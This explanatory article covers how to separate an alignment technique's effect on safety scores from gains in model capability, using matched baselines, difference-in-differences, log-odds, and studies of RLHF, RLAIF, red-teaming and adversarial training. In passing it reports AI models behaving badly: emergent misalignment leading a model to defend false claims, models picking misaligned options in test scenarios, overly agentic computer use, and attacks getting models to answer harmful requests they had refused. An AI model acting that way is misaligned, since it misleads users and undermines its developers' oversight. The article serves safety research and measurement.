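# Separating an alignment technique's effect from the capability of the model it is applied to

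## Why a rising safety score may not be the technique's doing

An alignment technique is a way of training or running an AI model that is meant to make it behave as its developers and users intend and cause less harm. Researchers usually judge a technique by a safety score, which measures how often the model behaves acceptably on a fixed set of tests, and compare that score with an earlier one. But safety scores also change as models become more capable, even when no one has applied a new technique. Researchers who test a technique on a newer or larger model may therefore credit the technique with gains that came from the model's greater capability.

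### Models, training and benchmarks

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. The result, before any alignment technique is applied, is the base model. It continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions or turn down dangerous requests, so developers train it further. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses example answers written by people or another model. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges with an AI model. Since SFT often comes before preference training, the "untreated" model in a test of RLHF is commonly an SFT model rather than a base model.

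General capability is the ability that raises a model's scores on most knowledge, reasoning and coding tests at once. A safety benchmark is a set of tests with a scoring rule for some kind of unwanted behaviour. For example, AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes using software tools, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of pass/fail outcomes. The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) listed measuring progress and comparing models among the intended uses, but they often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks that way.

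### What changes between two releases

A new release usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. The developer may have made the model larger, collected different data, changed the training recipe and adopted a new alignment technique. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the report published alongside the model), Anthropic described the model as an improvement over Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. Because this compares two finished products, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from alignment training and how much would have appeared in an equally capable model without it.

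People can also make the opposite mistake and credit capability with a technique's effect. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the link between safety scores and capability, pointed out that more capable models tend to come later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. Safety may therefore rise with capability across released models because of the techniques developers used. One of the researchers behind the post agreed that such a correlation does not establish causation.

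### Splitting a score into parts

It helps to write the safety score as a sum:

S = f(c) + T × g(c) + e

Here S is the score, c is the model's general capability, and f(c) is the score a model of that capability would get without the technique. T is 1 if the developers applied the technique and 0 if they did not. The technique effect, g(c), is the difference in score between the same model with and without the technique. It depends on c because a technique may work better or worse on a stronger model. Finally, e is noise.

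The formula does not require f(c) to rise with c. A more capable model may follow a safety instruction more accurately, but it can also do more damage. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is far more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but an evaluator may still judge it worse on safety because it could help with weapon design in ways that GPT-2 could not. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

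The noise has several sources. A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its developers could have included, and a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Test conditions also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how the response format (multiple choice or open-ended) and the software around a model affect its measured safety. The choice of models also adds uncertainty to any pattern found across them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first saw what looked like a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the sets of seven they drew at random from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

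An invented example shows how the parts add up. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and for now there is no noise.

| | Without the technique | With the technique | Technique effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| New model | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Change from old to new | 15 | 13 | −2 |

Suppose the developers announce that the safety score rose from 55, for the old model without the technique, to 78, for the new model with it. The new model would have scored 70 without the technique, so 15 of the 23 points gained came from the newer base model and 8 came from applying the technique to it.

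The rise from 55 to 78 can also be split in the other order. Applying the technique to the old model first adds 10 points, and then moving to the new model adds 13. Both splits are correct. They differ by 2 points because the technique does less for the new model, and those 2 points can't be assigned to one cause alone. For a developer deciding whether to keep the technique, the useful number is 8, because that is how many points the new model would lose without it.

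The score of 70 is also the one most likely to be missing, because a developer has little commercial reason to finish and test a version of the new model without the technique. Without that score, the other three are little help in estimating the technique's effect on the new model. If the untreated new model would have scored 78, the technique now adds nothing, but if it would have scored 58, the technique adds 20 points, twice its old effect. Researchers call the missing comparison model a matched baseline because it differs from the treated model only in the technique under test.

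A flat score is just as hard to interpret. If the untreated score in the example instead falls from 55 to 47 while the treated score stays at 65, the headline gain is zero, but the technique's effect grows from 10 points to 18. Anthropic reported a similarly flat result for Claude Opus 4.6. Its capabilities broadly improved and its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of Opus 4.5, with increases in a few specific areas, such as overly agentic behaviour when the model operates a computer. That result is equally consistent with alignment training having changed little and with better training having offset a new tendency to misbehave.

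### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a technique "works" may mean that it helps the model it was applied to, that it will help more as models grow, or that the current generation of models is safer than the last. The same table of results can support one of these claims and contradict another.

The claim that the technique helps this model depends on comparing 70 with 78, which requires a matched baseline at one size and enough test questions to rule out luck. If the benchmark has 300 pass/fail questions and the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 3.6 points. The 8-point difference is a little over twice that, which is fair but not overwhelming evidence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on the failures of AI agents, concludes that fine-tuning aimed at safe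 behaviour did have a real effect, cutting vulnerability substantially more than capability growth alone would predict.

Testing whether the technique helps more as models grow requires matched baselines at two or more model sizes. In the example, the effect shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the new model also had fewer failures to remove. The technique eliminated 10 of the old model's 45 points of failure, or 22%, and 8 of the new model's 30, or 27%. The effect is therefore weaker in points but stronger as a share of the remaining failures, so a researcher has to choose a scale and defend the choice. The 2-point change is also hard to detect. With 300 questions, its standard error is about 5.3 points, and the benchmark would need roughly 8,600 questions for the change to equal two standard errors. Testing all the models on the same questions and comparing them item by item usually lowers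 the number needed, but a trend in the effect remains harder to establish than the effect itself.

The claim that this generation is safer than the last needs no matched baseline. If the developer released both models with the technique, the comparison is 65 against 78, and a customer choosing between the two products need not care where the 13 points came from. But the claim does require measuring both models against the same standard. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, argues that Anthropic raised one of its capability thresholds by rewording it, while presenting the change as a clarification. If so, the finding that Opus 4.8 falls short of the new threshold does not show whether it would have reached the old one.

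Judging an alignment technique also requires a measure that tracks danger, and a rate of bad behaviour may not do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over the company's earlier models. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin, but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Both can be true, because if a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by half. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a milder case, in which the alignment risk is very low but higher than for earlier, less capable Sonnet models.

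A metric can be sound for one of these claims and unsound for another. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from actual outcomes, and researchers use it to test whether a model's confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue that it may work well for comparing techniques on a single model, where accuracy changes little. Across different models, the score mostly reflects which model is more accurate.

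### Safety gains beyond the capability trend

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) plotted a safety metric against general capability to compare two possible improvements on a model A. Model B scores higher on safety and has the same capability, while model C scores higher on both. They argued that model B is the clearer improvement, because greater capability can help or harm safety, so the overall effect of moving to model C is uncertain. They called such side effects on capability "capabilities externalities" and asked that safety research improve safety more than it would have improved by default.

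Their argument applies to RLHF. People who compare answers tend to prefer those of a smarter model, so training on preferences about summaries or computer code can make a model more capable as well as better behaved. The technique then changes c in the formula. Suppose the technique in the example raises the new model's capability to a level where untreated models score 73 instead of 70. The technique effect is still 8 points, the difference between having the technique and not having it, but any equal rise in capability would have brought 3 of those points. The other 5 are differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying rise in capability would bring.

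Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety metric and ordinary capability tests, and report both results. Their example was anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers were generally better at it, even without a special method. Some methods did better than the classifier's accuracy would suggest, and Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety researchers to look for this kind of gain. They also considered the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems. They replied that many neglected safety problems do not need such systems, and that the rest of the field would advance capability anyway.

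In July 2022, Scholl (2022) proposed theName "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing* for a related problem, making oneself or one's project look more helpful to AI alignment than it is, by analogy with greenwashing. Ren and colleagues later gave the word a narrower, more technical sense, presenting capability gains as safety gains, after finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which accompanied their paper, concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that do not shrink as models improve, since the others will get attention regardless.

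One commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* objects to the comparison with greenwashing because outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. This objection applies less to the narrower sense of "safety washing", since anyone with the safety and capability scores can check whether the safety score rose by more than the capability scores would predict. That check is only as reliable as the safety benchmark, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

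## Comparing treated and untreated models at each size

The most direct way to find out what an alignment technique contributes is to compare a model trained with it to one of the same size trained without it. Developers usually don't train the untreated model. Researchers who train both at several sizes within one model family can measure the technique's effect at each size and see how it changes as the models grow.

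### Building the grid

Researchers start with a family of models that differ in size but share a design, training data and training method. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each was roughly four times as large as the one before, and all were trained on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text.

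At each size, the researchers copy the model, apply the technique to one copy, and test both copies on the same questions. Both copies start with the same capability, so subtracting the untreated copy's score from the treated copy's cancels the f(c) term in the earlier formula and leaves only the technique's effect and noise.

A second subtraction compares the effects at two sizes. Statisticians call the result a difference-in-differences:

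D = (large treated − large untreated) − (small treated − small untreated)

If the old model in the earlier example is the small one and the new model is the large one, D = (78 − 70) − (65 − 55) = −2. Subtracting one technique effect from the other also removes any error that is the same at both sizes. Suppose every treated model receives an extra instruction that adds 3 points by itself. Each technique effect is then 3 points too high, but D is still correct. If the instruction helps the large model more than the small one, part of the error stays in D.

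Comparing a small treated model with a large untreated one shows how much extra size the technique can make up for, rather than its effect at a given size. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What has to stay equal

In practice, several other things tend to change along with the technique, and each of them can distort the subtraction.

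| Keep equal | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that training starts from) | One model has had more pretraining, and its extra capability looks like a technique effect. |
| Data | The treated model sees more or better text and improves for that reason. |
| Training compute | Longer training changes a model more, whatever its purpose. |
| Prompt | Instructions or examples in one model's prompt do some of the technique's work. |
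| Chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins) | The score reflects a familiar or unfamiliar format as well as the technique. |
| Tuning effort | Researchers pick the best of many treated runs and compare it with the only untreated one. |

Tuning the treated model more than the untreated one can create an apparent effect. Suppose a technique does nothing, but scores vary by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the treated model and keeps the best will, on average, see a gain of about 3.7 points over a single untreated run. Trying the same number of settings for both models, and scoring the chosen ones on fresh questions, removes most of this advantage.

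*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares two kinds of fine-tuning. One teaches a model to play a historical figure. The other produces emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on many other subjects. The researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement, challenged it and counted how often the model defended it. Llama 3.3 70B defended the claim 56% of the time after the misalignment training and 14% after the role-play training. But the misaligned model had trained on far more examples, and the researchers were concerned that the extra training compute could have explained the gap.

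Sturgeon and colleagues trained new role-playing models from the same base models as the misaligned ones, with the same recipe and number of examples (4,000 in one comparison and 7,049 in another). The role-playing models defended false claims 2–10% of the time and the misaligned models 33–49%, so the amount of training does not explain the difference in behaviour. The result was less clear for a second measure, which estimates from a model's internal activity how far it represents a claim as true. With 4,000 examples, the smaller base model barely shifted on this measure under either kind of training. The researchers also used different false claims for the two kinds of model, so the test was not matched. Neither kind of training was a safety technique, though the same control would work for one.

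A difference in chat templates is easier to overlook. A base model is not trained with one, so researchers often give it plain text and give the aligned model its usual template. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) examines how this affects studies that subtract a base model's internal activity from an aligned model's to see what alignment training changed. Such studies commonly summarize the change by its effective rank, defined here as the number of separate directions needed to account for 95% of it. When both models received the same template, the effective rank fell by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, from 46 directions to about 12, and by factors of 2.2 for Qwen and 2.0 for Gemma.

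Even then, harmless questions also produced the largest remaining change. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average change on harmless questions from the change on harmful ones, a difference-in-differences across question types instead of model sizes. The result lined up much better with a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. Its cosine similarity with that direction (1 means the same direction) rose from between 0.18 and 0.39 to between 0.50 and 0.86.

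These figures describe internal activity, so they don't show how much a mismatched template would distort a safety score. But format can affect behaviour. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, much more than their alignment prompt did.

### Percentage points and log-odds

In the example, the technique effect falls from 10 points to 8 but grows as a share of the remaining failures. Log-odds give a third answer. The odds of an acceptable answer are the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of unacceptable ones. The technique raises the small model's odds from 55/45 to 65/35, or from 1.22 to 1.86. It raises the large model's odds from 70/30 to 78/22, or from 2.33 to 3.55. In both cases the odds grow by a factor of 1.52, and the natural logarithm of that factor is the effect in log-odds:

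ln(65/35) − ln(55/45) = ln(78/22) − ln(70/30) ≈ 0.42

Measured this way, the technique is equally strong at both sizes. Points are the natural choice for a developer who wants to know how many failures the technique will prevent. Log-odds are better for comparing its strength across models that start from different scores, because a score has less room to rise as it approaches 100.

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are already so high that they have little room to rise. An effect of 0.42 in log-odds raises a score of 50% to about 60%, but it raises a score of 95% only to 96.7%. On a benchmark with 300 questions, the second gain is five more acceptable answers, which is about the size of a typical chance error. If all the large models in the comparison score above 95%, a technique that still works can appear to have stopped working.

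Switching to log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because log-odds magnify tiny differences near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 297 acceptable answers out of 300 to 299 is an effect of 1.1, more than twice the effect in the example, and it comes from only two questions. A perfect score has no finite log-odds. Harder tests are a better solution. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is a study of attacks on language models. It used a different attack strength for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, and plotted several results on a log-odds scale.

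### The first grids

Three studies from Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 set the pattern for this kind of comparison, with models much weaker than today's. In the first, Askell and colleagues tested a prompt made of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They placed it before each question in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which they had written about 200 pairs of answers. With the prompt, models chose the better answer more often, and their accuracy rose faster with size. Larger models also did somewhat better without the prompt, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tried to separate alignment from capability when writing the test, so only the gap between the prompted and unprompted models measures the prompt's effect.

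Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with size when the prompt was used. When the models had to continue toxic text, the larger reductions appeared only from about 12 billion parameters, so a researcher with access only to small models could have concluded that the prompt did little.

In the same study, Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 human judgements between pairs of models, and people's preference for a model rose steadily with its size up to 13 billion parameters. But every model in this test had some version of the prompt or had learned to imitate its effect, because a completely unprompted model was unlikely to keep to the format of a conversation. Without untreated models for comparison, the judgements show how size affected preference among treated models but not how much the prompt added.

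A prompt takes very little effort to apply, so a prompted model is a useful second baseline for techniques that take more. If an RLHF-trained model beats the plain model but not the prompted one, the developer could have had the same gain by prompting, without any training.

In the second study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether RLHF caused an alignment tax, a loss of general capability due to alignment training. On average across seven tests of knowledge and language, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. With worked examples, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. Worked examples show any model what kind of answer is expected, so some of the large models'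 gain without them may have come from getting better at recognizing what kind of answer was expected.

RLHF also improved the large models' results on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with size. The technique caused this improvement, but it isn't necessarily differential safety progress, because RLHF raised the same models' general scores too. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

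The third study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), compared four treatments at three model sizes. It solved the problem of the unprompted model by giving the plain models a single example conversation. The other treatments were a 14-conversation prompt, RLHF and rejection sampling, in which the model writes 16 answers and a preference model (a model trained to predict human judgements) picks the least harmful. Rejection sampling therefore uses far more compute for each answer than the other treatments. A team of 324 paid workers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers, without knowing which model they were talking to.

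On one of the study's two measures, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds of model showed no trend with size. This is the study's best-known result, but the measure is a harmlessness score from the preference model, and RLHF had trained the models to raise that kind of score. When the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any treatment. These ratings are noisy, since reviewers who rescored a sample of the conversations often disagreed, so they could have hidden a modest trend. The result would still be more convincing if it had also appeared on a measure that played no part in training.

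The trend is also hard to interpret because Ganguli and colleagues paired each model with a preference model of the same size. The largest RLHF model's advantage over the smaller ones may therefore come from its own size, the size of its preference model, or both. Howe and colleagues add that three sizes are too few to identify a clear trend.

The 14-conversation prompt had reduced toxicity on a fixed set of test passages, but in red-teaming with live attackers, Ganguli and colleagues found no discernible difference between prompted and plain models. They suggested that the passages were less adversarial than people actively looking for weaknesses. A grid can therefore correctly measure a technique's effect on one test without that effect carrying over to another.

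### Robustness across more sizes

Howe and colleagues later built a much larger grid to study adversarial robustness, or how well a model holds up when someone alters its input to make it fail. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The technique was adversarial training, in which a model trains repeatedly on inputs an attacker has altered.

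Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one less than a fiftieth of its size. Size generally made less difference among the Qwen models.

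Adversarial training helped at every size. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Large and small models benefited in proportion, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but did not widen it. Large models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each round used more. The technique looks better on large models if every model gets the same number of training examples, but better on small ones if every model gets the same compute. A comparison at equal training therefore needs to specify the unit of training as well as the unit of the technique's effect.

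Howe and colleagues also ran a test with no untreated models. They measured how often an attack could make Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already gone through safety training, answer harmful requests they had previously refused. This time, robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers believe the safety training is responsible, because larger models learn more from each example, although the result alone would suggest that larger models are naturally harder to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also compares Qwen2.5 chat models, at three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and finds that the benefit of size differs between types of attack.

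Howe and colleagues also counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the attack, because a wrong answer might otherwise have reflected a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. The drawback is that models of different sizes are then scored on different questions. In the test with harmful requests, the smallest model refused about 56% of them before the attack, while the largest refused 98%. The smallest model's result therefore leaves out many of the requests on which it was weakest, which probably makes it look more robust than it is.

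### Measuring what the technique costs

With a matched baseline, researchers can measure the alignment tax and the alignment gain from the same starting point. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define them as follows:

F = C(before) − C(after)

R = A(after) − A(before)

C is the model's average score on a set of general-capability benchmarks, so F is the tax. A is the share of answer pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred, so R is the gain. "Before" refers to the model that preference training starts from.

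Kim and colleagues look for training data that maximize R − F. This formula gives a point of preference accuracy the same weight as a point on a capability benchmark. A developer might well value them differently, so reporting F and R separately is more useful. In one of their experiments, two subsets of the preference data produced the same gain of 3.33 points, but one reduced general capability by 0.08 points and the other by 0.84. The capability loss therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

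Measuring the tax also helps explain a safety gain. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. The treated model's training data included about 1% extra text, synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On questions related to the synthetic documents, the untreated model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the treated model 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

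A third model received the same amount of synthetic text, but about AI systems behaving badly, and its rates were 51% and 40%. The content of the documents, rather than the mere addition of synthetic text, must therefore account for most of the improvement. The effect persisted after all the models had gone through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the first set of questions were then 34% for the untreated model and 9% for the treated one.

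Greater capability does not explain the gain either. Across seven benchmarks, the untreated model averaged 49% after this further training, while three versions of the treated model averaged 45–47%. Losing capability can sometimes make a model look safer, for example by leaving it too weak to carry out a harmful task. But these questions offered only two options, so a model that could not understand them would choose the misaligned one about half the time, far more often than 9%.

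The size of the capability loss is less certain than the safety gain. In the version with synthetic documents throughout training, scores on two of the seven benchmarks fell by 11 points, while others hardly changed. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat the training with different random starting points, so they don't know how much of the drop was due to chance. All the models were the same size, so the experiment provides strong evidence that the technique helped this model but none about whether its effect would grow or shrink in a larger one.

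## AI feedback against human feedback: the size of the feedback model

A matched baseline ensures that two models start with the same capability, but a technique can add capability during training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) often does this, because the feedback model that compares answers may be much larger than the model being trained. If a small model improves more with AI feedback than with human feedback, AI feedback may be the better technique, or the small model may have learned things from the larger feedback model that the human judges did not teach it.

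The difference matters most to developers of the largest models. They can train a small model on a large model's judgements, but they have no larger model to judge their largest one, so any gain that depends on the feedback model being larger will not carry over to it.

### Where a stronger model can enter

RLAIF usually has five steps:

1. A teacher, which can be a person or an AI model, writes example answers, and developers use them for SFT.
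2. The resulting SFT model writes pairs of answers to new prompts. Sometimes another model supplies one answer in each pair.
3. The feedback model picks the better answer in each pair.
4. Developers train the SFT model towards the preferred answers. They may first train a reward model, which learns to predict the feedback model's choices, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.
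5. An evaluator, again a person or an AI model, compares the finished model's answers with those of another model.

A stronger model can be used at every step except the fourth. If it serves as a teacher, the smaller model acquires its knowledge directly by learning to reproduce whole answers. The smaller model gets less from each example when the stronger model only provides feedback, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, but this adds up over tens of thousands of pairs.

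Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and only one of two candidate answers mentions a dangerous interaction. A small feedback model may pick the answer that reads more smoothly, while a larger one recognizes the interaction and picks the answer that mentions it. Training a small model on the larger model's choices makes it more likely to give such warnings, which raises its safety score, but the knowledge behind the improvement came from the larger model.

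Training one model to reproduce another's output is called distillation. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that training a reward model on an AI model's preferences is a form of distillation. Distillation could therefore also explain any gain from RLAIF when the feedback model is larger than the model being trained. To test this, researchers can train the same small model on the larger model's answers instead of its judgements.

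### A weak teacher and a strong feedback model

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They had noticed that the answers in popular SFT datasets came from GPT-3.5, while the feedback in RLAIF came from the stronger GPT-4. A model trained this way learns from GPT-4 only at the feedback stage, so it could improve there even if imitating GPT-4's answers would work at least as well.

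The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude were the teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude were the feedback models. They trained the RLAIF models with SFT on 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on feedback for the other 90%. They trained the comparison models with SFT on all the prompts. In an earlier test on Llama 7B, SFT on all the prompts was barely better than SFT on 10%, so the RLAIF models lost little by having less SFT data.

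Sharma and colleagues scored each model on AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. An AI evaluator compares the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. The results with GPT-4 were as follows:

| Teacher | Feedback model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | The usual baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | More than 10 points above the baseline for most base models |
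| GPT-4 | None | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 feedback |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

In the second row, Llama 7B gained much less than the other models. When Claude replaced GPT-4, RLAIF again added more than 10 points to models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, and SFT on Claude's answers again did about as well or better.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between teacher and feedback model accounts for virtually all of RLAIF's gain. Their results support the slightly narrower claim that GPT-4's feedback improved the models taught by GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4's answers would have improved them at least as much. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would have credited the feedback method with a gain that came from access to GPT-4.

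The small gain in the last row may be partly due to how the researchers built the pairs. One answer in each pair came from the teacher and the other from the smaller SFT model, because this worked better than having the SFT model write both. If GPT-4 nearly always preferred its own answer, its choices would have added little to what the SFT model had already learned by imitation.

Sharma and colleagues also tuned SFT more than DPO, trying several learning rates (how much a model changes at each training step) for SFT but only one for DPO. Equal tuning might have helped RLAIF, but it would have taken a large improvement to restore a 10-point advantage.

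### Why imitation can beat feedback

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a bandit problem, a simplified setting in which a learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, each with a reward. Their version has 100 actions. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and a weak student mostly around the 40th.

In one run, the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. In the other, it receives feedback on 500,000 pairs of its own actions, with the true reward deciding which is better. The researchers fit a reward function r to this feedback and calculate how often the student should now pick each action a:

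new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(r(a) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β, set to 0.1, limits how far the student moves from its old probabilities. Because the formula multiplies those probabilities, an action the student almost never picked tends to stay rare. Suppose an excellent action has a reward 0.5 higher than a common one, but the student used to pick it a million times less often. The formula raises the excellent action's probability relative to the common one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which still leaves it about 6,700 times rarer.

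The student that imitated the teacher earned a higher average reward, although its choices varied more. A lower β would in theory help the student that learned from feedback, but it would also let that student exploit errors in the fitted reward. Learning from feedback could still earn the higher reward if the student's own attempts included actions better than the teacher's.

This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4's judgements of weaker answers were no more useful than GPT-4's own answers. It explains the runs with GPT-4 in both roles less well, because their pairs included GPT-4's answers.

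### Limits of the ShareGPT experiments

In every comparison, the feedback model was also the evaluator, with the same instructions in both roles. That should favour RLAIF, which trains a model to produce answers the evaluator rates highly, and it makes the strong results from SFT more surprising. But GPT-4 may rate answers in its own style more highly, which would help models trained to imitate it. Human evaluators, or an AI evaluator from another developer, could have shown how much either bias mattered. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, so the experiments don't show whether feedback and imitation are equally good at making a model safer.

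Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People can often recognize a detailed, accurate answer that they lack the time or knowledge to write, so SFT on human answers may leave much more for feedback to improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also gives the ease of comparing answers as a reason for collecting preferences. An AI model, however, may need more compute to judge two answers than to write one, because it has to read both.

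### Feedback from a model of the same size

Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained the Extra Small version and used the much bigger Large version as the main feedback model. They also ran reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with an Extra Small feedback model. In a variant called direct RLAIF, the Extra Small feedback model scores each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so no reward model is needed. Human raters judged the results.

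| Training | Summaries preferred to SFT model's | Helpful answers preferred to SFT model's | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback, Large | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| AI feedback, Extra Small | 68% | – | – |
| Direct RLAIF, Extra Small | 74% | 66% | – |

The smaller feedback model agreed with human preferences on summaries 62.7% of the time, against 78.0% for the larger one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smaller model chose the same position again in 56% of cases, compared with 18% for the larger model. Averaging over both orders reduces the effect of this bias, but it doesn't help when the model can't tell which summary is better.

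Even so, training with the smaller feedback model produced summaries that people preferred to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger one. Given the reported p-value of 0.07, the larger model's true advantage was probably between zero and about 6 points. Raters also tend to prefer longer summaries. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the preference rate was 59% for both feedback models and 61% for human feedback. A larger feedback model therefore explains little of the gain on this task.

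The helpfulness experiment is stronger evidence that AI feedback can work without a more capable model. The feedback model and the model in training started as the same checkpoint, and people preferred the trained model's answers 66% of the time. The evidence is slightly weaker because another AI judge helped select the final version of each model and may have contributed some capability of its own.

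These results are compatible with those of Sharma and colleagues. The SFT model for summaries was trained on a Reddit dataset, and the comparisons included no model trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large. Training on the larger model's answers might have helped more than training on its feedback.

AI feedback clearly beat human feedback only on harmlessness, by 88% to 76%, and the gap stayed about the same after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues got this result with the Large feedback model and did not repeat it with a smaller one, so the effect of the feedback model's size remains unknown for harmlessness, the task most relevant to safety.

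### Feedback-model size in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar advantage on harmlessness. In Anthropic's method, a model first answers harmful prompts, criticizes its answers according to written principles and revises them. The researchers use the revisions for SFT. A feedback model then compares new pairs of answers, applying one of 16 principles each time. It supplied 182,831 judgements about harmlessness, and people supplied 135,296 about helpfulness. Human raters found the resulting models more harmless than models trained entirely on human feedback.

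The feedback model was usually a pretrained language model with no further training. On 438 test comparisons, larger models were better at identifying the more helpful, honest and harmless answer, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human judgements. Models with 52 billion parameters were the largest in the study and presumably had no larger model to learn from, so distillation is an unlikely explanation for the results at that size.

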